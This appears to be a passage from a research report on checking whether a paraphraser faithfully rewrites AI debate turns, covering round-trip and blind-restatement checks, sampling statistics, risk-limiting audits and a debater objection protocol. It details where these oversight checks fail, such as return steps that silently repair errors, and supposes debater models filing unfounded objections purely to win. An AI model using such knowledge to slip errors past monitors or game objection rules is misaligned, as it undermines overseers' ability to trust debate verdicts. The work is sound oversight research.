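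With h at 30% and a at 10%, the check would miss 27% of material errors and flag 10% of faithful turns even if the comparing model made no mistakes. The factor (1 − a) makes the miss rate slightly too low, because it counts an error as caught when the return step repaired it and then added a different one. The check then flags a bad turn for the wrong reason, and a person who looked into the flag might well dismiss it.

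A more capable model probably adds fewer errors but may also repair more, because repairing a text takes the same skill as guessing what its author meant.

Most of what researchers know about round-trip checks comes from machine translation, where people have used them for decades. Someone who can't read Finnish can still check a Finnish translation of an English text by having it translated back and comparing the two English versions. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) scores language models on round trips through 29 languages for this reason. The method requires neither reference translations nor a judge with a better command of the language than the models being tested.

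Debate doesn't have this problem, because the original turn and its rewrite are in the same language and an auditor can read both. So a round trip needs another justification, such as stopping the checker from reading the original's meaning into the rewrite.

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) reviews the earlier studies of round trips. In 2005 Harold Somers used the idiom "tit for tat" to show that a bad translation can come back perfect, because a program that translates an idiom word for word into nonsense can translate the words back again. Somers also found almost no correlation between the BLEU score of a translation and that of its round trip. BLEU doesn't measure meaning, so the choice of score may partly explain this result.

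Later work with better measures found round-trip scores more reliable for whole systems than for single sentences. Oksanen reports that Moon, Cho and Park (2020) found that scores based on meaning agreed well with human ratings of translation systems, but only weakly with ratings of individual sentences. Newer evidence supports the result for whole systems. In *ConsistencyChecker*, Hong, Yu and You (2025) passed paragraphs through chains of three round trips and measured how much of the meaning remained. Their scores correlated above 0.7 with the automatic ranking of systems in a 2024 translation competition. This shows agreement between two automatic methods, not agreement with human ratings.

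Averaging would explain the pattern. Rewriting a text back happens to fix some errors and add others, but over hundreds of sentences this affects all systems to a similar degree, so the better system still comes out ahead. On a single sentence, one such fix decides the result. It is therefore reasonable for an overseer to use round trips to choose between two paraphrasers, but the evidence for them is weakest on individual turns, which are what an audit has to check.

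#### What people do with a back-translation

The user studies, as Oksanen reports them, had mixed results. All involved people who could not read the translation itself. In a 2021 study by Zouhar and colleagues with 52 users, seeing a back-translation made people more confident in their translations but did not make the translations better. In a 2023 study of physicians by Mehandru and colleagues, back-translation exposed a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did.

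Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked English speakers to decide whether a Spanish translation was fit to share. Of the four kinds of feedback they tried, back-translation improved those decisions most. It also led to less over-reliance than explanations written by a language model (7.2% versus 13.3%).

These findings are compatible, because a back-translation can help someone decide whether a text contains an error that survives the return trip and still falsely reassure them about errors that don't. False reassurance is the greater worry for debate. Almost anyone who saw a reconstruction that reads just like the original would believe the rendered turn is faithful, even if the model had fixed the turn's errors while rewriting it back.

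#### A return step that learned to repair

Oksanen's own experiment shows how strong the repair effect can become. He used 5,332 test items from operator manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages, each item containing one planted error. The error was a changed number or unit, a word replaced with its opposite, a weakened obligation, or a missing negation or condition. A small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B, then translated each faulty text back into English, once as released and again after training on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer.

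Training made the back-translations much less useful for finding errors. The share of planted errors still visible in the English fell from 87% to 67%, excluding removed conditions, which the automatic scoring handled badly. For weakened obligations, it fell from 94% to 30%. In one Estonian text, "must" had been weakened to "should" in an instruction about collecting used oil, and the trained model's English changed it back to "must". Oksanen compared a sample by hand without knowing which model had produced which text. He saw the weakened obligation in all nine back-translations from the untrained model and in none of the nine from the trained one.

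A standard translation-quality score rose from 80.0 to 84.9 over the same training, so anyone choosing a back-translator by that score would have picked the one that hid more errors.

The training data probably explain this. In 40% of the pairs where the English manual expressed an obligation with a word such as "must", a faithful back-translation of the other language had no such word, often because that language used a plain imperative. The model could therefore learn to put "must" in English instructions whether or not the source expresses an obligation that way. Something similar could happen in debate. Belem and colleagues found that paraphrasers tend to make tentative claims firmer. If a model were trained to reconstruct original turns from paraphrased ones, its training data would pair many firm sentences with hedged originals. It could then learn to add hedges, which would hide the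 paraphraser's most common error.

The return step also added errors. On text unlike anything in the training manuals, a judging model rated 80.5% of the untrained model's back-translations as having the same meaning as the English, compared with 67.8% of the trained model's. None of these texts contained a planted error, so many of the mismatches would have been false alarms.

Oksanen also used the same small model as a direct checker that read both texts and reported differences. Before training, it caught 22% of the planted errors (again without conditions) and flagged 19% of unmodified text, which is close to guessing. After training on synthetic errors, it caught 90% and flagged 3%. But 19 of the 20 alerts Oksanen inspected on real Finnish translations were false.

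Before training, the round trip scored 87% and direct checking scored 22%. Part of that gap comes from generous scoring, because the rules searched each back-translation for the exact value Oksanen had planted, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Still, the result suggests that a weak model may be able to rewrite a text before it can reliably compare two.

### claimcheck: the case for blind restatement

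In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest test of blind restatement. Their problem comes from formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The proof is useless if the specification doesn't match what the user wants. For example, if the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

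Amster and colleagues' tool uses two models to check whether a specification matches its requirement. Claude Haiku 4.5 reads only the specification and states in English what it guarantees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reads that statement and the requirement, but not the specification, and decides whether the two express the same guarantee. Amster and colleagues argue that showing one model the requirement and the specification together would give the answer away, because a model that has just read "sort a list" expects to find a description of sorting.

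One test item required removing the first element of an array. The specification had one wrong index, so it described removing the last element instead. In the blind restatement, the result contained "all elements except the last one", and the second model identified the mismatch.

The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages, of which 1,854 are faithful and 1,380 are not. More than half of the faithful specifications (1,029) are rewrites that keep the original's meaning, for example by adding a double negation. A checker that only detects edits will wrongly flag these rewrites, so the benchmark, unlike LexFlip, can measure false alarms.

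#### The results

Amster and colleagues report macro recall, the average of two shares: the faithful pairs that the checker passes, and the unfaithful pairs that it disputes. In terms of the two audit rates:

> macro recall = 1 − (miss rate + false-alarm rate) ÷ 2

A checker that passes everything has a macro recall of 50%, however few errors the test set contains.

The fairest comparison is with a single call to the same judge that includes both texts and the notes given to the two-step tool. These notes list harmless rewrites and the kinds of mismatch to look for.

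| Macro recall (%) | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, no notes | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with notes | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Restatement, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Blind restatement | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Blind restatement scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than a single call with the same notes. It scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than a single call without notes, but almost half of that gain came from the notes.

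Most of the improvement was in false alarms. On Lean, the largest set, the false-alarm rate works out at about 30% for the informed single call and 13% for blind restatement, but the miss rate rose from 4.1% to 11.6%. If 100 rendered turns included 10 with material errors, blind restatement would cut false alarms from about 27 to 11 and raise expected misses from 0.4 to 1.2. An overseer who cares mainly about misses would prefer the single call on these numbers, even though its macro recall is lower. The miss rate also rose on Isabelle and Rocq, by at most 3.3 points, but fell from 7.7% to 5.5% on Dafny.

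The researchers then changed the tool one part at a time. When the restating model could see the requirement, macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. This average drop was small because the tool did as well or better on faithful pairs, while the share of unfaithful pairs it caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. That pattern is to be expected if a model that knows the intended meaning writes it into the restatement. For debate, this is the study's strongest reason to keep the original away from the restating model.

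Letting the judge see the specification alongside the restatement lowered its score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, mostly because it disputed more of the faithful pairs. The equivalent in debate would be giving the comparing model the original, the restatement and the rendered turn together. On this evidence, that arrangement does worse, even though the comparing model could check the restatement against its source.

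#### Stronger judges gain less

Amster and colleagues repeated the test with three other judges, using the version in which the judge also sees the specification. Restatement raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with its reasoning mode off, by 1.0 to 27.0 points over a single call with the specification, depending on the language. It raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 3.6 to 13.1 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest of the judges, already scored 92.2 to 95.6 with the single call, and restatement changed its score by less than a point in either direction.

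This version of the tool had added only 0.5 to 2.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 4.2 to 6.0 for the fully blind version. The test therefore doesn't rule out that fully blind restatement would help a strong judge a little, though scores above 90 leave little room for improvement.

Given this pattern, how useful round trips are for debate depends on which model does the audit. If the overseer trusts a strong model, asking it directly may work just as well with one fewer call. But the trusted model may well be weak, and weak models gained most from round trips here. Oksanen's untrained model fits the same pattern.

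### Mathesis and Monty: less favourable comparisons

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, found the opposite result in a similar task. They had models translate mathematics problems into the formal language Lean, and compared ways of telling whether the translation was faithful. The test used problems from Gaokao-Formal, their collection of 488 problems from China's college entrance examination. They measured F1, which combines precision (how often the checker is right when it picks something out) with recall (how much of what it should pick out it finds):

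> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The round-trip check had an F1 of 0.65, a model that judged the two texts directly had 0.85, and the researchers' own method had 0.92. That method splits the problem into premises and conclusions, compares each with the formal version, and rejects the whole translation if it finds any major mismatch.

F1 and macro recall aren't on the same scale, but the direction of the result clearly differs from claimcheck's. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. According to Amster and colleagues, the Mathesis comparison used a single model, DeepSeek-V3, in every role. That model is now old, and its prompts may have been weaker. Amster and colleagues also used mostly planted errors, whereas Yu and colleagues tested mistakes a model had made while translating.

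The last difference counts against round trips in debate, because a paraphraser's errors will also be a model's own mistakes. An example from Yu and colleagues suggests why these may be harder to catch. The original problem asked about the sum of the first n terms of a sequence numbered from 1, but the formal version summed terms 0 to n − 1, which made the statement unprovable. A model restating the formal version could naturally write "the sum of the first n terms", which would hide the error. It is less likely to hide a planted error such as a negated theorem. Negation made up 92% of the unfaithful items in claimcheck's Isabelle set and 83% in its Rocq set.

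A third comparison was nearly a tie. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) had models translate English statements about Java programs into formal ones, then measured how well each checking method ranked correct translations above incorrect ones. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct translation outranks a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

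All the methods scored fairly close to guessing. A direct judge scored 0.622, a simple round trip 0.610, and the researchers' tool, Monty, 0.659. Monty restates the formal version in English, then checks whether each clause of either text has a counterpart in the other, as in two-way entailment scoring. It also uses the surrounding program as context, and without it Monty's score fell to 0.618. The direct judge had this context too, but the simple round trip did not, so the small gap between their scores is weak evidence about the round trip itself.

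The effect of context suggests that in a debate the restating model should get the earlier rendered turns, which the judge has also read, and nothing else. A debater in round three may say "that figure is irrelevant", and a model without rounds one and two can't identify the figure. With those turns, its restatement would show what a reader in the judge's position could get from the new one. If the judge knows little about medicine, a restating model with similarly limited knowledge might even reveal that a reader can no longer learn about dropouts from "per-protocol analysis", but nobody has tested either idea.

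### From formal language to arguments

claimcheck, Mathesis and Monty all compare English with formal language. Any claim about rewritten arguments is an inference from them, and some of claimcheck's advantage probably won't carry over. Part of it came from turning code into English, so that the judge could compare two texts of the same kind. An original turn and a rendered turn are already both English. Part of it also came from discarding redundant logic, such as "and true" added to a theorem, which paraphrasers don't write.

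The benefit of hiding the original from the restating model seems more likely to transfer to prose. A model that has read the debater's argument can read its meaning into a vague paraphrase, just as it can with a vague specification. The closest measure of this benefit comes from the experiment that gave the restating model the requirement, where the gain from blindness was 0.8 to 3.0 points of macro recall. That range is still a guess for prose, but a better one than 4.2 to 6.0 points.

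Arguments also differ from specifications because their meaning lies in their structure, and Amster and colleagues say that their benchmark doesn't cover such texts. Blind restatement might work well for arguments, since a restating model could report a turn's conclusion and the reasons given for it. If the paraphraser had changed "so" to "also" in the drug argument, the restatement would list a conclusion without a reason. Claim-by-claim entailment scoring would probably miss that change. But restatement is a form of summary, so it may itself lose hedges and restrictions. If the restating model drops a "may" that the paraphraser kept, the result is a false alarm.

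A simple direct test would compare blind restatement with a single call that has the same information, using real debate turns, faithful paraphrases and paraphrases with known errors. Until someone runs it, blind restatement is a reasonable second check for an overseer with a weak auditor, and there is little reason to use reconstruction on individual turns.

### DELEGATE-52: what chained round trips measure

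Round trips can also measure how reliably a model rewrites in general. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark with 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, subtitles and crystallography. Each editing task comes with its inverse. For example, one task splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and its inverse merges the files back in date order. A model carries out the task, then the inverse in a fresh session, and a program compares the result with the starting document.

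The researchers had 19 models each make ten round trips, or 20 edits, starting each trip from the result of the previous one. By the end, about half of the content was missing or wrong on average. The three best models of the time lost about a quarter.

| Content preserved (%) | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
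| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

The 25% figure would greatly exaggerate the damage from one neutral paraphrase. A paraphraser rewrites each turn once, so the first column is more relevant. Debate turns are also much shorter than the test documents. GPT 5.4 preserved 97.3% after one round trip with documents of about 1,000 tokens (perhaps 750 words), compared with 90.1% at 10,000 tokens. Test tasks such as splitting and merging files are also harder than restating a paragraph. Newer models may do better too, since scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7% to 71.5% over 16 months.

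Models reproduced the document almost perfectly in most round trips, then lost 10 points or more in a single one. These sudden failures accounted for about 80% of the damage. They occurred in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 14% for the other two models in the table. If paraphrasers fail in the same way, their average quality is a poor guide to the next turn, and an audit has to find a few badly damaged turns among many good ones.

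Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. A check for missing numbers or a sharp drop in length would therefore become less useful as paraphrasers improve.

#### When a round trip can stand in for one rewrite

Laban and colleagues want to know how well a model edits, but they observe only what remains after two edits. Their method rests on several assumptions, some of which they state and some of which follow from the design:

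- The edit must be reversible. Laban and colleagues limit the benchmark to such edits. Neutral paraphrase isn't fully reversible, because it removes style on purpose, and no model could recover a debater's exact metaphors from the neutral version.
- The model must really attempt the edit. One that left the document unchanged would get a perfect score. In debate, a paraphraser that barely touched the turn would pass a round trip easily and leave all the rhetoric in place.
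- The return step must not repair errors from the first step. The fresh session prevents the model from looking at the original, but not from guessing what it contained.
- The comparison must respond to changes in meaning and ignore changes in wording. The researchers wrote a separate program for nearly every field to read each document into its parts. General similarity measures and a GPT 5.4 judge agreed with these programs only moderately, and explained at most a quarter of the variation in their scores.

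Even if all of this holds, the score covers two steps, so estimating the quality of one requires assuming how the loss divides between them. If each step preserves the same share of the content, GPT 5.4's 94.3% after a round trip implies about 97.1% per step (the square root of 0.943). But the score would also be 94.3% if the first rewrite lost nothing and the return step caused all the loss.

A round-trip check has to compare the original text with the version rewritten back, and in debate this is the hardest condition to meet. No program can reliably split an argument into claims, hedges and reasons the way one can split a recipe into ingredients and quantities, so the overseer has to rely on a model's judgement.

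When an audit flags a turn, every retry should start from the original turn. If the paraphraser revises its own last attempt instead, each retry adds another rewrite, as in the chained experiments, and content lost in one version is unavailable to the next.

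## Spot checks against the originals: what a sample can show

Entailment scores and round trips take little enough compute to run on every turn, but no published test shows how often they miss an error in a real debate. A spot check covers fewer turns more carefully. If the sample includes turns that the automatic checks passed, it can also show errors that those checks missed.

The procedure has five steps:

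1. The auditor stores both versions of every turn, so that nobody can change them later, and draws a sample at random.
2. Each pair goes to a checker, who may be a person or a model but not the judge of that debate.
3. The checker works through a written list of error types, from omissions to broken links, and notes whether each error found could change the verdict.
4. A second checker confirms or rejects each reported error, and the auditor records the result.
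5. If a material error is confirmed, the auditor corrects the turn and reruns the debate from that point with a new judge.

The rerun matters because the opponent may have answered the faulty wording, and the first judge can't forget having read it.

Veterinary scientists do something similar when they test some of a country's cattle to show that the whole population is free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that such a programme must define what counts as a case before testing begins. In a spot check, the written list provides that definition.

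Their review also supports using a second checker. The usual calculations assume no false positives, because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. Without similar follow-up, a checker who wrongly flags 2% of faithful turns would have a 70% chance of reporting at least one error in 59 faithful turns.

### The chance of finding an error

Let e be the share of rendered turns that contain a material error, and s the checker's catch rate, which is 1 minus the miss rate. A randomly chosen turn then reveals an error with probability es and reveals nothing with probability 1 − es. If the turns are independent, n of them all reveal nothing with probability (1 − es)ⁿ, so:

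> chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − es)ⁿ

Meletis and colleagues give the same formula for finding at least one infected animal. The table applies it to a paraphraser that makes a material error in 5% of turns.

| Turns checked | Perfect checker (s = 1) | Checker who catches 70% (s = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 51% |
| 59 | 95% | 88% |
| 85 | 99% | 95% |

If 5% of rewritten turns contain an error, a perfect checker who reads 20 turns will find no errors more than a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a perfect checker has to read 59 turns, and a checker who catches 70% of errors has to read 85.

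The auditor can estimate s by planting known errors among the sampled turns and counting how many the checker reports. This will probably overestimate s, because planted errors tend to be more obvious than a paraphraser's own.

### What a clean sample rules out

If the checker finds no errors at all, the true rate could still be above zero. Medical researchers have the same problem when none of the patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact upper limit. To get a 95% bound, find the error rate p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

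> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a perfect checker finds no errors in 100 turns, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 2.95%. The "rule of three" approximates this bound as 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of turns checked, which gives 3% here. The approximation works because the bound p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

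*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, but recommends first checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. In a spot check, the measure of thoroughness is the catch rate, s, which is the share of material errors the checker would notice. If s = 0.7, a clean sample of 100 limits the rate of errors the checker would notice to 2.95%, so the limit on all material errors is 2.95% ÷ 0.7, or about 4.2%.

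Both formulas assume that the turns are independent, but a paraphraser that misunderstands the topic of a debate may get several of its turns wrong. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a correction for animals from the same herd, known as the design effect:

> design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of animals sampled per herd, and ρ measures how alike animals in the same herd are, from 0 (no more alike than any other animals) to 1 (identical). Suppose an auditor checks all six turns in each of ten debates, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then 2, so the 60 turns provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. Checking one turn from each of 60 debates instead avoids this loss of information.

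### A reliable paraphraser and a safe verdict

A random sample measures how reliable the paraphraser is but does little to protect any particular verdict. Suppose 500 of a system's 10,000 paraphrased turns contain material errors, and a checker that catches 70% of such errors reads 100 randomly chosen turns. The checker should find three or four errors, enough to show that the paraphraser has a problem, but about 496 of the 500 faulty turns will probably remain undetected.

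The chance of catching the error in any one faulty turn is:

> chance of catching a given error = share of turns checked × catch rate

If 1% of turns are checked and a checker notices an unfaithful rewrite 70% of the time, the chance of catching any particular one is 0.7%. Checking a tenth of all turns would raise that to 7%, and checking every turn would raise it only to 70%. The rule-of-three bound, by contrast, depends on the number of turns checked and hardly at all on the total. If 100 checked turns contain no errors, the bound is almost the same whether the paraphraser has written 10,000 turns or a million.

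### Choosing which turns to check

An auditor can find more errors with the same effort by checking suspicious turns more often. Suppose 1,000 turns contain 50 material errors, and the 200 turns with the lowest entailment scores contain 30 of them. The table shows what a perfect checker could expect to find by checking 100 of the turns.

| Group | Turns | Errors | Random sample | Targeted sample |
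|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entailment score | 200 | 30 | 20 turns, 3 errors | 80 turns, 12 errors |
| High entailment score | 800 | 20 | 80 turns, 2 errors | 20 turns, 0.5 errors |

The targeted sample contains 12.5 errors on average, compared with 5 for the random one. To get the true rate across all turns, the auditor has to estimate each group's rate separately and weight it by the group's share of all turns: 15% × 0.2 + 2.5% × 0.8 = 5%. Using the targeted sample's 12.5% directly would overstate that rate.

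This correction only works if the auditor draws turns at random within each group, including the group that looks safe. If nobody checks the high-scoring turns, the audit misses the 20 errors among them, which are the ones the entailment model failed to detect. Twenty random turns from that group are barely enough. About 60% of the time they would contain no errors, and the estimate for all turns would then be around 3%. The estimates would still be right on average over many samples, but an overseer who wants a precise error rate has to give up some of the gain from targeting.

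Auditors can also concentrate on the turns that matter most to the verdict. They could find these turns by removing one turn at a time from a transcript and seeing whether a model judge changes its answer. The test should use the original turns, because a rewritten turn that has lost its best point may look unimportant. Auditors can also choose turns that a debater has objected to.

### Risk-limiting audits in elections

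Election officials also compare a scanner's record of the votes with the original paper ballots. Some rules fix the share to be checked. California, for example, has required each county to hand-count the votes in 1% of its precincts. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) argues that fixed-percentage audits generally don't limit the risk of confirming the wrong winner. Checking a fixed 10% of debate turns would have the same weakness.

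A risk-limiting audit continues until the evidence is strong enough. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, give a stopping rule for a risk limit of 10%. Auditors draw ballots at random, compare each with the machine's reading, and may stop once the number checked, n, satisfies:

> n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) ÷ m

The margin m is the winner's lead over the runner-up divided by the number of ballots cast. o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of ballots on which the machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote and by two, and u₁ and u₂ are the numbers on which it understated the lead by one and by two. The machine overstates the lead by two votes when it gives the winner a vote that belongs to a loser.

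If the winner leads by 4,000 votes to 3,500 on 10,000 ballots, m is 5%. The auditors can stop after 96 ballots if all of them match. A single one-vote overstatement raises that number to 124, and a two-vote overstatement raises it to 236. If the sample never satisfies the rule, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. In Merced County in 2011, auditors confirmed two contests by checking 198 of 7,120 ballots, all of which matched. They had published the machine readings beforehand so anyone could confirm that the readings didn't change.

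If the reported winner really lost, the audit is guaranteed at least a 90% chance of reaching a full hand count. This doesn't mean that 10% of confirmed results are wrong, since most reported winners did win. The audit also can't overturn a correct result if the hand count is accurate.

An overseer can apply the same idea to a paraphraser. For example, the overseer might accept the paraphraser only if a checker finds no material errors in 59 random turns, and otherwise compare every turn with its original. With a perfect checker, a paraphraser that makes errors in 5% or more of its turns would have at most a 5% chance of passing. If the checker caught only 70% of the turns with errors, the sample would need 85 turns to keep that 5% limit.

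Spot checks work less well for a single verdict. Lindeman and Stark estimate that auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California from about 97 of 13.7 million ballots. So few would have been enough because reversing such a wide lead would take a huge number of misread ballots. A debate has no comparable margin, and one missing sentence may decide it. The chance of catching that error is the share of turns checked times the checker's catch rate. A checker who catches 70% of errors therefore has a 30% chance of missing it even if they read every turn, and cannot limit the risk to 10%.

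Rerunning a debate is also a weaker last resort than a full hand count in an election. The hand count settles who won, but a rerun can change the verdict for reasons unrelated to the correction, and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### When the correct reading is disputed

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that all such audits assume the paper record is good enough for a full count to give the right result. Debate has an advantage here because a computer can store the original turns exactly. But Lindeman and Stark also assume that each ballot has a correct interpretation under rules fixed before the audit starts, and arguments often have no such interpretation.

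Even ballots can be ambiguous, as when a voter leaves a faint mark beside a name. Fuller, Pai and Russell (2024), in *The Decisive Power of Indecision*, cite estimates that machine and hand readings differ on up to 0.5% of ballots, partly because of ambiguous marks. They propose that the machine's record list every possible reading of an unclear mark. They also design an audit for disputed elections that lets each candidate submit a competing record of the ballots, but their proofs cover only candidates who win or lose under every reading of the unclear marks.

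A debate auditor could borrow this test by giving a model judge each plausible version of a disputed turn. If the verdict never changes, the dispute doesn't matter. The number of transcripts to judge doubles with each disputed turn that has two readings, so five such turns produce 32 transcripts.

People disagree about meaning far more often than about ballots, which is the larger problem. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) reports that pairs of the law students whose ratings Baral reused gave the same score only 26% of the time, though exact matches are hard to reach on a ten-point scale. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people rated texts from several language tasks on four qualities. On an index where 1 means identical ratings, agreement was 0.70 to 0.77 for paraphrases, the lowest of the tasks, compared with 0.84 overall. The paper attributes the lower agreement partly to the unclear boundary between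 keeping the meaning and acceptably changing the structure.

Annotators' agreement can be low even for mild rewrites. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports low to minimal agreement between two annotators on paraphrases that replaced words with synonyms or switched between active and passive voice. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that an uneven mix of labels affects reliability estimates, so kappa needs careful interpretation when errors are rare.

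Suppose two checkers read the same 100 turns. Each flags five, but they have only two in common. They agree on 94 of the 100 turns, yet disagree on six of the eight that either checker flagged. By chance alone they would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

Narrower questions may help checkers agree. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), two annotators judged whether a model had correctly applied a specified type of paraphrase, with a kappa of 0.80. The texts and task were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that asking "Has a hedge disappeared?" may work better than asking "Does this mean the same?" Checkers would still have to judge for themselves whether losing the hedge could change the verdict.

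The auditor also has to decide how to count the six disputed turns. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) describes a cautious rule in which auditors assume the worst interpretation of any ballot they can't find. Similarly, counting every disputed turn as an error gives an error rate of 8%, while counting only the errors both checkers found gives 2%. Reporting both figures would be more honest than choosing one. Checking 10,000 turns instead of 100 would make each figure more precise but wouldn't narrow the gap between them.

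## Objections by debaters: procedure and incentives

A random sample will usually miss the one faulty sentence that decides a debate. The debaters are better placed to find it, because each can compare the rewrite with its own original argument, reads everything the other side writes, and is more likely to lose if the judge underrates its case. An objection procedure lets them correct the rewritten turn before the judge reads it.

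### One possible protocol

1. The paraphraser rewrites a turn. Both debaters receive the original and the rendered turn, while the judge waits.
2. Either debater may file an objection. The objector marks a span of the rendered turn, quotes the original words that the span should convey, and proposes a correction in the same neutral style. The objection contains no argument.
3. A checker other than the judge compares the span with the quoted words.
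4. If the checker upholds the objection, the correction replaces the span. If the checker rejects it, the span stays and the objector loses one of, say, three chances. An upheld objection uses up nothing.
5. If the checker can't decide, the judge receives the rendered span and the correction side by side, without learning who proposed which.

The objector contests an omission by marking where the missing words belong. It contests an addition by leaving the quotation empty and asking the checker to delete the span. A short program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the original.

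The opponent replies only after the text is settled, so both sides answer what the judge will read. In the last step, both versions are in neutral style, so the judge still doesn't see the debater's own prose.

Suppose the "no" debater in the drug-trial example writes:

> The drug may have cut relapses by 20% among patients who finished the twelve-week course. But 31 of 90 patients did not finish, so the trial cannot show what happens to everyone who starts the drug.

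The paraphraser returns:

> The drug cut relapses by 20% among patients who finished the twelve-week course. But 31 of 90 patients stopped early because of side effects, so the trial does not show what happens to everyone who starts the drug.

| Span in the rendered turn | Original words | Objector | Correction | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cut" | "may have cut" | "No" debater | "may have cut" | Upheld |
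| "because of side effects" | None | "Yes" debater | Delete | Upheld |
| "31 of 90" | "31 of 90" | "No" debater | "more than a third" | Rejected |
| "does not show" | "cannot show" | "No" debater | "cannot show" | Undecided |

The "no" debater has no reason to mention the invented side effects, because they make the drug look worse, so its opponent has to correct them. The "no" debater's objection in the third row is frivolous. "More than a third" is true and sounds more alarming, but the rendered turn already gives the figure correctly, so the debater loses a chance to object.

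The last row is a real disagreement. "Cannot show" suggests a flaw in the trial that further analysis couldn't fix, whereas "does not show" allows that the researchers might still find the answer in their data. The judge sees both phrases, though many readers would treat them as equivalent.

### When objecting pays

Carro and colleagues told their debaters that winning was the primary objective and forbade them to concede. A debater instructed this way will object to a rewrite whenever objecting raises its chance of winning, even if the rewrite is faithful.

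Let p be the chance that the checker upholds an objection, G the gain in the objector's chance of winning if so, and L the loss if the checker rejects it. Objecting pays on average when:

> p × G − (1 − p) × L > 0, which means p > L ÷ (G + L)

If a successful objection gains a debater 10 percentage points and a failed one loses 2, objecting helps on average only when the chance of success is above 2 ÷ 12, or one in six. An objection with an even chance of success gains 4 points on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.8 points.

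Losing a chance to object hurts a debater only if it might need that chance later. Suppose a debater has one chance left, a later turn has a 25% probability of containing an error worth 10 points, and the checker would correct that error 80% of the time. Losing the chance then lowers the debater's expected score by 0.25 × 0.8 × 10 = 2 points. After the final turn, losing a chance has no effect, so any objection that might succeed is worth filing. To deter frivolous objections at that stage, an overseer needs another penalty, such as a deduction from the debater's score in training.

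How large the penalty should be depends on how well the checker can tell valid objections from unfounded ones. Suppose the checker upholds a share v of valid objections and a share f of unfounded ones. A penalty deters unfounded objections without discouraging valid ones if:

> f × G ÷ (1 − f) < L < v × G ÷ (1 − v)

The table applies this to three kinds of dispute, with invented values for v and f and a gain of 10 points throughout.

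| Dispute | Valid objections upheld | Unfounded objections upheld | Unfounded ones stop paying above | Valid ones stop paying above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing number | 95% | 2% | 0.2 points | 190 points |
| Lost hedge | 80% | 10% | 1.1 points | 40 points |
| Shade of meaning | 30% | 20% | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |

A 2-point penalty for rejected objections deters unfounded objections about numbers and hedges, but not about shades of meaning. A 5-point penalty would deter those too, but it would also deter valid objections about shades of meaning and valid objections to small errors. If a lost hedge lowers a debater's score by only 1 point, objecting under the 5-point penalty would lose the debater 0.2 points on average, so the debater would let the error stand. Several such errors could together decide a debate.

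If the checker upholds valid and unfounded objections equally often, no penalty can discourage the unfounded ones more than the valid ones. Simulations in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) suggest that this can happen when a weak model checks hard material. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to multiple-choice questions, then accepted or rejected them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the initially correct answers without any change and 15% of the wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Comparing two phrases should be easier than checking an exam answer, but an overseer would still have to measure the checker's accuracy on arguments as hard as those in the debate.

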